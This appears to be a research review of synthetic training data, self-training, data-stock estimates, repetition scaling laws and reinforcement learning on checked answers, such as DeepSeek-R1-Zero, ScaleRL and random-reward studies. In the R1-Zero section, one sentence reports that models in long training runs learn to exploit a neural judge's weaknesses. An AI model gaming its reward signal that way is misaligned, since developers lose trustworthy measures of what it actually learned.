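The paper contributes a mathematical game that isolates the problem of recognising AI text. An opponent chooses a language from a known collection and reveals valid sentences from it one at a time. The player has to reach a point after which it produces only new, valid sentences. In the harder version, the opponent may also present the player's earlier outputs, including the wrong ones, as real examples. If the possible languages can be put in a numbered list, the player can still succeed eventually, but it may lose any guaranteed limit on how many examples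 it will need, even a limit that depends on the language. For some larger collections, the player can win the ordinary game but not the harder one. The game leaves out everything particular to neural networks, so it can't predict what happens to a commercial model. It does show that a learner's own mistakes can be a lasting obstacle when they aren't labelled as its own.

Because of this difficulty, Shumailov and colleagues expect data from real human interactions to become more valuable, and they see an advantage for companies that collected web text before AI output became common.

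### A model trained on its own unprompted text

Most experiments on collapse look for harm over many generations. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a single round of training on its own text can improve a model. This makes it the most direct test of the claim that models do not improve by writing. The researchers used base models, which have been through pretraining but no later stage. They gave each model only the marker that opens a text and let it write up to 1,024 tokens at a time. They did not grade the results or choose the best ones, but they did remove passages that overlapped with the test questions. The model then trained on about 5 million tokens of this text 40 times over. For comparison, other copies trained on the same amount of text from Common Corpus, a public collection of training text.

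Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, improved at answering school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and choosing sensible endings to short passages (HellaSwag). Both scores rose over the first 20 to 30 passes and stayed up. The model also became modestly better at writing short programs. On school mathematics problems (GSM8K), the gain depended on the temperature used to generate the training text. Text generated at the highest temperature, 1.25, produced a sharp early gain that then faded almost to nothing, while text from lower temperatures produced smaller, steadier gains. Training on Common Corpus did not produce the same improvement in mathematics and made the model worse at programming.

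The same procedure did little for LLaMA-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. The model did not improve at mathematics and became substantially worse at programming. Its scores rose modestly on multiple-choice comprehension tests, but training on Common Corpus often helped as much or more.

Qwen2.5-0.5B learned most from its own text, followed by text from the larger Qwen2.5-7B and then text from Qwen3-8B, a more capable model with a different training recipe. Text from LLaMA-3.2-1B helped least and often did harm. Qwen's text helped the LLaMA model no more than that model's own text did, so Qwen's text was not better in general.

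Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that training a model on its own text brings out abilities it already has but can't reliably create missing ones. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writing, good and bad, and doesn't always use the best of what it knows. On their account, the training strengthens patterns the model already supports, which would explain why Qwen improved at mathematics and LLaMA did not. They also cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning with random or incorrect scores improved a Qwen model's mathematics but failed on LLaMA models.

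The researchers tested whether the gains came from practising memorised material, using Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. They gave each model the openings of 40,000 passages from that text and counted how many it could complete word for word. After training on its own output, the 6.9-billion-parameter version could recite 34 passages of ordinary prose, down from about 540, while its ARC-Challenge score rose by about 2.5 points. This is strong evidence against that explanation. The evidence for the researchers' own explanation is less direct. They attribute the differences between sources to "compatibility" between the text and the model, but they describe this as a hypothesis and don't measure compatibility separately from whether the training helped.

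Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, show how a model can gain from its own output without new information, and why the gain may not last. They study linear regression with more parameters than examples. The first model learns from noisy labels, so it picks up a lot of accidental detail along with a real pattern. Each later model learns from its predecessor's predictions on new inputs. Weak, accidental detail fades faster than a strong pattern, so the error falls at first and rises later. In one case that follows from their formulas, with twice as many parameters as examples, the error falls from 4.1 to 1.1 in three rounds, then climbs towards 25, the error of a model that has learned nothing. The comparison with Qwen is only suggestive, because Alemohammad and colleagues trained repeatedly on one fixed set of text and did not generate new text between passes.

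If such gains come from abilities already in the model, writing more text should soon stop helping. Alemohammad and colleagues report that larger amounts of synthetic text brought little additional stable benefit, but they don't give the measurements. These amounts are tiny by commercial standards. By the lower of the earlier estimates, Google's models write 5 million tokens in less than a twentieth of a second. To use the temporary gain in mathematics, a developer would also have to stop training near the peak, and finding the peak requires a set of problems with known answers, which the text doesn't contain.

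## Rewriting human text when new text runs short

Keeping the original human text protects a series of models from collapse, but it doesn't supply the extra text needed under the Chinchilla formula as compute grows. A developer who runs short of new documents can train on the old ones several times, or have a language model rewrite them and train on both versions. Researchers have measured how much each method helps.

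### How much human text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* how much public text people have written. They multiplied the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of text on a page. After allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, they arrived at roughly 510 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10 to 40 percent of web text seemed good enough to train on, but models could train on that part several times, which brings the effective stock to about 400 trillion tokens.

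The largest training sets then held around 10 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues expected a single training run to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. This would happen about a year sooner if developers kept training models on more text than Chinchilla's division of compute between model size and data would give them.

In October 2026, the early end of that range looks unlikely. At 2.4-fold growth a year, the largest training sets should now hold nearly 60 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek reports a little over 32 trillion for V4. Growth at the same rate from there would reach 400 trillion in about three years. An estimate based on training compute gives a similar date. The stock would last until training runs use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 500 times a level the largest runs have probably already passed, so at fivefold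 growth a year they would reach it in four years at most. Both calculations are uncertain because some leading developers don't disclose the size of their training sets. Transformer's 2024 article *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* reports that Villalobos himself considered the 2030s more likely than 2028.

Clean text is scarcer than these totals suggest. For an experiment in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted a trillion tokens of good, unduplicated web text. They started from a public collection of 4 trillion tokens, but about 80 percent were duplicates. After cleaning the rest and dropping the longest documents, they had 482 billion left.

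Paying people to write more wouldn't help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Language models write 49 to 110 trillion tokens a day by the estimates given earlier, which matches the whole indexed web every five to ten days. If that output could replace human text, the shortage would disappear.

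### Several passes over the same text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters for one to 1,500 passes over their text. Repeating the text a few times raised the loss very little. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion different tokens. On a loss of about 2, that difference is 0.01, a fifth of the reduction Chinchilla would have gained from the next tenfold increase in compute.

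To extend the Chinchilla formula to repeated text, they replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller, effective number:

D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes are worth as much as 3.7U tokens of new text, 16 are worth 10.5U and 40 are worth 14.9U. No number of passes is worth more than 16U.

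In this formula the benefit of repetition levels off but never reverses. Real models can overfit, which means that they memorise particular sentences at the expense of patterns that hold in new text, and their loss on new text then rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen but left it out, because they expected regularisation (adjustments to training that discourage memorising) to prevent it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put it back. In the simplest version of their law, repeated tokens count in full, but each further pass adds a penalty:

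L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

The penalty doubles if the model is twice as large and halves if the amount of unique text doubles. The researchers compared a more flexible version of this law with two earlier ones by training the model that each recommended for 500 million tokens of text and a fixed compute budget. The Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, recommended 700 million parameters and ten passes, and that model reached a perplexity of 20.4. Muennighoff's law recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes, which gave 19.3. Lovelace's own law recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which gave 17.7. Much stronger regularisation than usual cut the penalty by about 70 percent, which partly justified Muennighoff's hope for the technique.

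Also in May 2026, Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, published a law that separates the different tokens, D, from the total number processed, T:

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c · N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it is ln 32,000, or about 10.4. The fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the predicted loss between E and L₀, and when h is small, the law behaves much like Chinchilla's. The three terms of h account for too few parameters, too little training, and too many parameters for the amount of unique text.

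With unlimited passes the middle term vanishes, but the last one stays because T doesn't appear in it. A larger model then shrinks the first term and raises the last. The best size is where the two effects cancel, at α · a/N^α = γ · c · N^γ/D^δ, which gives

N\* = (αa · D^δ / γc)^(1/(α+γ))

D is the only quantity in this expression that a developer can change without changing the training method. If the supply of distinct text is fixed, the size of the largest model worth training is fixed too, and a bigger model does worse even with unlimited compute.

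Bryant and Liu tested their law by predicting the results of runs that used more compute or more data than the runs they had fitted it to. It had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 comparisons, including all ten based on published language-model runs. However, they observed the turning point most clearly and directly in small networks that recognise handwritten digits, where 60,000 images supported about 250,000 parameters. Their law also conflicts with that of Lovelace and colleagues, which gives no penalty to a model that makes only one pass, however large it is. Still, all three laws for repeated text imply that a fixed body of text keeps the loss above a limit higher than E, however much compute is used.

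### Rephrased web pages and generated textbooks

Training on a rewritten document might help a model more than another pass over the original, because the rewrite is not an exact repeat. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* tested this with more than 1,000 models. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used Mistral 7B, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, to rewrite some web pages in the clear style of an encyclopedia, turn others into questions and answers, and write textbook chapters from little more than keywords. They then trained new models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, of which Mistral had written 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. The rest was unfiltered text from Common Crawl.

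| Synthetic share | Rephrased pages, compared with web text alone | Textbooks, compared with web text alone |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | Clearly better | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| 67% | About as good as 33% | Worse |
| 100% | No better | Much worse |

When a third of the training mixture was rephrased text, models given large amounts of data reached the same loss as without it on a fifth to a tenth of the tokens. This large saving in text corresponds to only a modest gain in loss, because returns to text have already diminished so much. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, training on five to ten times as much text would lower Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 by only 0.03 to 0.04.

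In a finer search with about 400 more models, the best share of encyclopedia-style text was around 30 percent at every scale tested. The best share of question-and-answer text fell from about 50 percent in small runs towards 30 percent in larger ones. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5 percent in small runs and rose with scale. The 30 percent figure is approximate because the researchers list no shares between 20 and 50 percent for this search.

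Synthetic text also worked less well for larger models. When the researchers held the data at 50 billion tokens and increased the model's size, the advantage of the mixture with one-third textbooks shrank. They caution against assuming the same results for models above 100 billion parameters.

The choice of unfiltered web text as the baseline matters more. Common Crawl is full of menus, advertisements and broken sentences, and rewriting it as clear prose cleans it up. A good filter might have achieved some of the same gain without any rewriting.

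### Tables, questions and mathematics problems

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used web text that had already been through such filters. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, normally half synthetic and half from FineWeb-HQ, a selection of web pages with high educational value, and averaged the scores on 12 tests. Training on FineWeb-HQ alone gave an average of 11.8. Replacing half of it with encyclopedia-style paraphrases of the same kind of page raised the average to 13.1, but training on DCLM, another filtered web collection, gave 13.8 with no synthetic text.

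Bigger changes of format worked better. Rewriting pages as mathematics problems gave a score of 15.3, as tables 14.8, as FAQs 14.5 and as tutorials 14.3. Even low-quality pages became useful when rewritten. Replacing half the FineWeb-HQ text with tutorials made from such pages raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0.

Part of this gain may come from practice at the format of the tests. The table format, which ends each document with a question and its answer, raised the score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, by 18.7 points over DCLM, but it lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues distinguish better data from a better match with the benchmark, and they recommend keeping ordinary web text in the mixture because it restores common sense that the structured formats lack. Without any web text, the score for tutorials fell from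 14.3 to 12.3.

The same difference probably explains why the two studies disagree about the best mixture. Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60 to 80 percent synthetic text, at least twice the share the Meta study recommends. The Meta study measured how well models predict many kinds of human writing, which favours human writing in the training data, while Niklaus and colleagues measured answers to test questions. A developer has to decide what the model is for before taking a best ratio from either study.

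Both groups found that rewriting does not require a large model. In the Meta study, text from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was more useful than text from one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain and did worse at encyclopedia-style rewriting. Niklaus and colleagues found that the gains levelled off at about 1 billion parameters. Google's Gemma 3 scored 15.3 at that size and 14.8 at 27 billion, a difference not much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

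Following instructions perfectly didn't help either. Niklaus and colleagues inspected 1,000 mathematics problems from each of two similar-sized models. Qwen 3 included a problem and a solution every time, while SmolLM2 completed only 68 percent of its solutions, but models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. SmolLM2's documents varied much more, whereas 115 of Qwen 3's began with the same introduction.

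### The estimate of 300 billion tokens

These studies compare mixtures, but they don't tell a developer when to stop generating. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, give a widely quotable figure: gains diminish after about 300 billion synthetic tokens. Their system, SynthLLM, extracts concepts from web documents about mathematics, recombines them into new questions and has open models write the answers. They trained existing Llama models further on the results and fitted this formula to the error rate on MATH, a set of competition problems:

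L(D) = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

D_l represents what the model had already learned about mathematics, so the curve doesn't start from zero knowledge.

The longest runs used only 4.5 billion tokens, after which the 3-billion-parameter model solved 60.0 percent of the problems and the 8-billion-parameter model solved 71.3 percent. Everything beyond that is extrapolation. At 300 billion tokens, 67 times as many, the formula predicts 80.9 percent for the smaller model and 81.6 percent for the larger. At a trillion, it predicts 83.1 percent for the smaller and 82.6 percent for the larger. It would be strange for the weaker model to overtake the stronger one on the same data, so the predictions for such large token counts probably aren't reliable. The experiment also covers only further training in one subject, so it can't establish a limit for pretraining on rewritten text of every kind.

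### Where the gain comes from

Suppose a long forum post about weak tea in the mountains mentions that water boils at 93°C at 2,000 metres. A model that trains on the post has one chance to learn the fact, among unrelated remarks. A rewriting model can turn it into a question and answer, a row in a table of altitudes, or an exercise that works out the boiling point at 3,000 metres step by step. The fact still comes from the person who wrote the post, but the rewrites present it in several contexts and make the reasoning explicit.

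This explanation fits most of the results. Rephrased documents did better than textbooks that a model wrote from keywords, which drew more of their content from the model. A generator with a billion parameters was enough, as expected if it mainly reorganises the source text. Varied output did better than uniform output. But the explanation is incomplete, because the rewriting models had their own pretraining and instruction training, and some of what they learned very likely ended up in the text.

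When the knowledge does come from the rewriting model, that model also limits how much the text can teach. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a teacher's text was up to seven times as effective as real text, but the student's performance quickly converged on the teacher's. As in the tea example, the text carries only the probabilities of the model that wrote it, so training on more of it makes the student a more exact copy of the teacher, including its mistakes.

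Transformer describes an early example in which Stanford researchers trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For under $600, they got a model that performed comparably to GPT-3.5. This is a cheap way to approximate an existing model, but it offers no way to build one better than the original.

Rewriting human documents relaxes this limit, because the documents contain facts that the teacher may not have learned, and the human text in the mixture can correct some of the teacher's tendencies. The size of this effect is unclear. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, a teacher with 1 billion parameters still helped students with 6.2 billion, but those students trained on so little text that they may never have come near the limit.

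### Related documents in place of a teacher

Yang and colleagues removed the teacher. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a model first trains on a fixed collection of human documents. A search then finds pairs of documents on related subjects, such as a research paper and a program that implements it. The model trains to write the second document in each pair when given the first. It then takes documents from the collection and writes a new, related document for each. A new model of the same size trains on the human and synthetic documents together.

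Ordinary pretraining treats every document as separate, so it makes little use of the fact that two documents concern the same thing. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model has to infer the idea behind the first document, c, before it can write the second:

P(d₂ | d₁) = ∫ P(d₂ | c) · P(c | d₁) dc

On this account, the extra information was already present in the relations between the human-written documents. Unfiltered self-training, by contrast, starts only from the model's own probabilities.

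They tested the method on models with 3 billion parameters at two scales. In the smaller test, each model trained on 200 billion tokens. One trained on 10 billion human tokens repeated 20 times, another on the same human text repeated 12.5 times plus 75 billion synthetic tokens, and a third on 200 billion different human tokens. The larger test used a trillion training tokens, with 50 billion different human tokens and 125 billion synthetic ones. The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering tests.

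| Training text | Smaller test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Limited human text, repeated | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Limited human text plus synthetic text | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| Much more human text | 53.2% | 57.1% |
| Share of the possible gain from synthetic text | 42% | 48% |

A model without a stronger teacher therefore recovered a little under half of the gain that much more human text would have brought. This roughly matches a guess by Yunzhen Feng, who co-wrote *Strong Model Collapse*. Feng told Transformer in 2024 that synthetic text would probably keep improving models, but perhaps with smaller returns than human text. *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang's Stanford dissertation (2026), presents the method as a way to reduce reliance on human data, though the method still starts from a fixed amount of it.

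The synthetic documents helped despite many errors. Automated checks found factual mistakes in 15.1 percent of them in the smaller test and 8.7 percent in the larger, compared with 1.8 percent of the human documents. For example, one human-written review of San Diego coffeehouses complained about the baristas at Café Lestat, but one of the model's rewrites called the café the best in the city and its baristas amazing.

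The 48 percent figure should be read with caution. In the larger test, the model with "much more human text" had only 482 billion different tokens, about ten times the limited supply, and trained on them twice, although a smaller trial suggested that this repetition made little difference. The gain from synthetic text was only 0.84 percentage points. The comparison also equalises only the number of tokens that the final models trained on, which leaves out the computing needed to train the document writer and generate its text.

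The larger test's results are less encouraging when measured by perplexity. On OpenWebText2, a collection of ordinary web pages, synthetic text lowered perplexity from 5.74 to 5.21 in the smaller test, about half as much as more human text did. In the larger test, synthetic text lowered it from 4.51 to 4.49, about a sixth as much as more human text did.

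## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: training on answers that a checker accepts

Rewritten text gets most of its information from human documents, but a checker is another source. A model can write a solution that nobody has written before, and a program can then compare the final number with an answer key or run the code against a set of tests. The program doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, and its result shows whether the solution passed, which the model's own text doesn't.

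### Keeping the solutions that work

In 2022, a method called STaR applied this idea to questions that had known answers but few worked solutions. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each question, the software threw away the attempts with wrong answers, and the model trained on the rest before trying again. When the model failed a question, it got the correct answer as a hint, wrote reasoning that led there, and trained on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. ReST-EM, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, used a similar loop with larger models and many attempts per question. Alemohammad and colleagues cite both methods as examples of how developers normally filter synthetic text before training on it.

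The model improves because the filter removes its wrong attempts. A model that solves a certain kind of problem 20 percent of the time will stay at 20 percent if it trains on all of its attempts, as in the tea example. If it trains only on the correct ones and imitates them perfectly, it will be right every time. But it learns nothing from problems it never solves, and the software discards wrong attempts, which also contain information. The software also accepts lucky guesses as good solutions.

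### Sixteen attempts at each question

DeepSeek-R1-Zero also learns from wrong attempts. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how DeepSeek trained it. They started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual next stage of imitating human-written solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

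The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that each training step used 32 questions from mathematics, programming and logic, and that the model made 16 attempts at each. A program gave every attempt one score for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate, marked sections, but it did not judge the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to judge attempts, because models in long training runs learn to exploit such a judge's weaknesses.

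The software then compared each attempt with the others in its group. If r is an attempt's score, its advantage A is

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

An attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. To limit the size of each change, the software maximises this quantity for every attempt:

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

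Here ρ is the probability the updated model gives the attempt, divided by the probability the model gave it when writing it. The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so once a good attempt has become more likely by the fraction ε, raising its probability further brings no benefit until the model has written new attempts. A small penalty also keeps the model close to a recent copy of itself.

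### A group of eight

For example, suppose the model makes a smaller group of eight attempts at a problem and two are right. Ignoring the format score, right attempts score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Training therefore pushes up the probability of each right attempt more strongly than it pushes down the probability of each wrong one.

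The push is larger when an attempt's result is rarer among the eight. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are right, each gets only +0.38, while the wrong one gets −2.65. All the tokens in an attempt share its advantage, so a muddled paragraph in a correct solution becomes more likely along with the useful steps. This effect averages out over many attempts, because useful steps appear in correct solutions more often than muddled ones do.

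If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, each attempt's reward equals the group average (1 or 0), so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group about solving the problem. In the last part of R1-Zero's training, each attempt could run to 65,536 tokens, so a group of 16 could contain more than a million tokens without making the model better at mathematics.

This also determines which problems are worth training on. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of 16 attempts contains both right and wrong ones with probability 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶. That probability is nearly 100 percent at p = 50 percent, 81 percent at p = 10 percent, 15 percent at p = 1 percent, and less than 2 percent at p = 0.1 percent. It is also 15 percent at p = 99 percent, so as the model improves, problems that used to be informative become too easy and the developer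 needs harder ones.

### AIME scores and longer reasoning

DeepSeek tracked progress on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. According to Guo and colleagues, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. When it answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer, it reached 86.7 percent. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's.

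The model's reasoning before each answer also grew steadily over the run, into the thousands of tokens, although the scoring did not reward length. It began to check its work and try alternative approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Some of the improvement on AIME therefore comes from using more computation on each question, which the model had to learn to use productively.

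R1-Zero produced relatively little text during this training. It made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Even if every attempt had run to the maximum length, the total would have been 211 billion tokens, or 1.4 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which its base model was pretrained. By the lower of the earlier estimates, Google's models produce that much in less than half an hour. The right-or-wrong verdicts on all the attempts would fit in less than one megabyte.

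This would count as self-improvement under the definition in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), which allows outside checkers as long as people don't have to supervise the loop. But people still had to supply the questions and the means of checking the answers. The number of training steps and passes implies about 208,000 different questions. The base model had also been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this earlier training enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

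R1-Zero improved unevenly outside the subjects where its answers were checked. Its reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. It scored 46.6 percent on IF-Eval, an instruction-following test, compared with 83.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built with further stages of training. Some of those stages used human preferences, because qualities such as how good an essay is can't be checked with a simple rule.

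### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), only 3.75 percent of the compute used for pretraining. That figure comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who tried to do for reinforcement learning what Chinchilla's designers had done for pretraining. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems to measure progress, and fitted this curve to the share of attempts that were right:

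R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the score at the start, and A is the ceiling the score approaches (unrelated to the advantage above). C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For their best recipe, ScaleRL, the researchers estimated B at about 2 in one set of comparisons, which gives the following pattern.

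| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the possible gain | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | |
| 0.5 | 20% | 14 points |
| 1 | 50% | 30 points |
| 2 | 80% | 30 points |
| 4 | 94% | 14 points |
| 8 | 98% | 4 points |

Returns rise at first and then diminish quickly. Under the Chinchilla formula, the loss above E falls by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute, but here little gain remains after three doublings beyond the midpoint.

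Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a ScaleRL run, and the next 50,000 followed the forecast closely. In a comparison with recipes based on those of several AI companies, ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 61 percent, with a margin of error of about 2 points. An S-shaped curve for a percentage has to flatten by 100 percent, as with Shukla's benchmark forecast, but that limit can't explain a ceiling as low as 61 percent.

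The ceiling depends on the model, the training recipe and the set of problems, and the researchers found several ways to raise it. In one early comparison, calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised it from 52 to 61 percent. It also helped to drop groups in which every attempt got the same score, and to retire problems that the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time. Longer reasoning slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute. More compute in these runs also meant more passes over the same problems, so the curve doesn't show the effect of a steady supply of new ones.

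Not every run shows a plateau. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B for 200 steps, fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then continued training to step 350. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicts. The two curves were often almost identical over the first 200 steps, so a developer could not have used them to tell whether a run would level off. Forecasts were less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics.

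### Ten thousand times the compute

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes a much more pessimistic estimate from OpenAI's published charts. He compares two ways of raising the AIME score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Letting the model use 100 times as much compute per question raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

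Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as its predecessor. Earlier research suggests that matching the gain from one such step takes about 1,000 times as much inference, so by Ord's rule it would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He calls this an educated guess. One reason to expect poor returns from reinforcement learning is that it gives a model a single verdict of right or wrong on a solution of 10,000 tokens, whereas pretraining gives it a correct answer for every token.

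These returns were good enough while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, from 1 percent to 10 percent of the cost of pretraining, raises the total cost of training by only about 9 percent. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord thought leading companies were close to that point and expected at most another jump or two from scaling up reinforcement learning.

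Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that more inference is often the cheaper way to solve a problem that a model can already solve, but disputes the 10,000-fold figure. That estimate relies on slopes read from a few points on charts with most of the compute figures removed. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. On Epoch AI's reading of Khatri and colleagues' study, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of DeepSeek's method, though at far lower levels of compute than OpenAI's.

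Ord's figure is extremely sensitive to the slope. If the slope doubled, the same gain would need half as many tenfold increases, so a factor of 10,000 would become 100. His estimate is best read as a description of OpenAI's first two reasoning models. Epoch AI says the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, so reasoning at length may not stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December.

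### Could the base model already do it?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure also picks up solutions that a model finds only rarely.

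Yue and colleagues compared base models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. The base models also gave high probabilities to the trained models' solutions. The researchers conclude that the training they studied made good solutions more frequent without creating new ones, whereas imitating a stronger model could extend what a model can solve.

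Accuracy can rise while coverage falls. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 percent of the time and another 0.5 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is about 5 percent, but with 1,024 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. Reinforcement learning then raises the first rate to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero, because the approach the second problem needs rarely led to a correct answer in training. Pass@1 rises to 45 percent, while pass@1024 falls from nearly 100 percent to 50 percent.

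Results at high values of k are hard to interpret because a model can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks numbers at random has a 64 percent chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the untrained model had valid solutions for five of the six problems the researchers could judge, and the trained model for four of six. These checks rule out guessing as the main explanation, but the samples are too small to show which model can solve a wider range of problems. The researchers found the same crossover in programming, where passing every test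 by luck is nearly impossible.

More recent work also suggests that base models already have much of the ability. Alemohammad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karan and Du, who nearly matched the performance of models trained with reinforcement learning by sampling from a base model in a more elaborate way, without changing its parameters.

### Gains from random rewards

Even random rewards can raise a model's score. In 2025, Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers at random, and its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, reports that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

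Rewards decided by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, and their effects on a token's probability should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues suggest that the clipping rule makes training favour what the model already tends to write. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 2 percent can rise only to 2.4 percent before the next batch of attempts, while a token at 90 percent is not limited, because its cap would be 108 percent. Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which worked well on these problems, could therefore grow stronger without any information about which answers were right.

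Others suspect that the model had seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead Qwen to retrieve memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's, and finds that updates from random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is.

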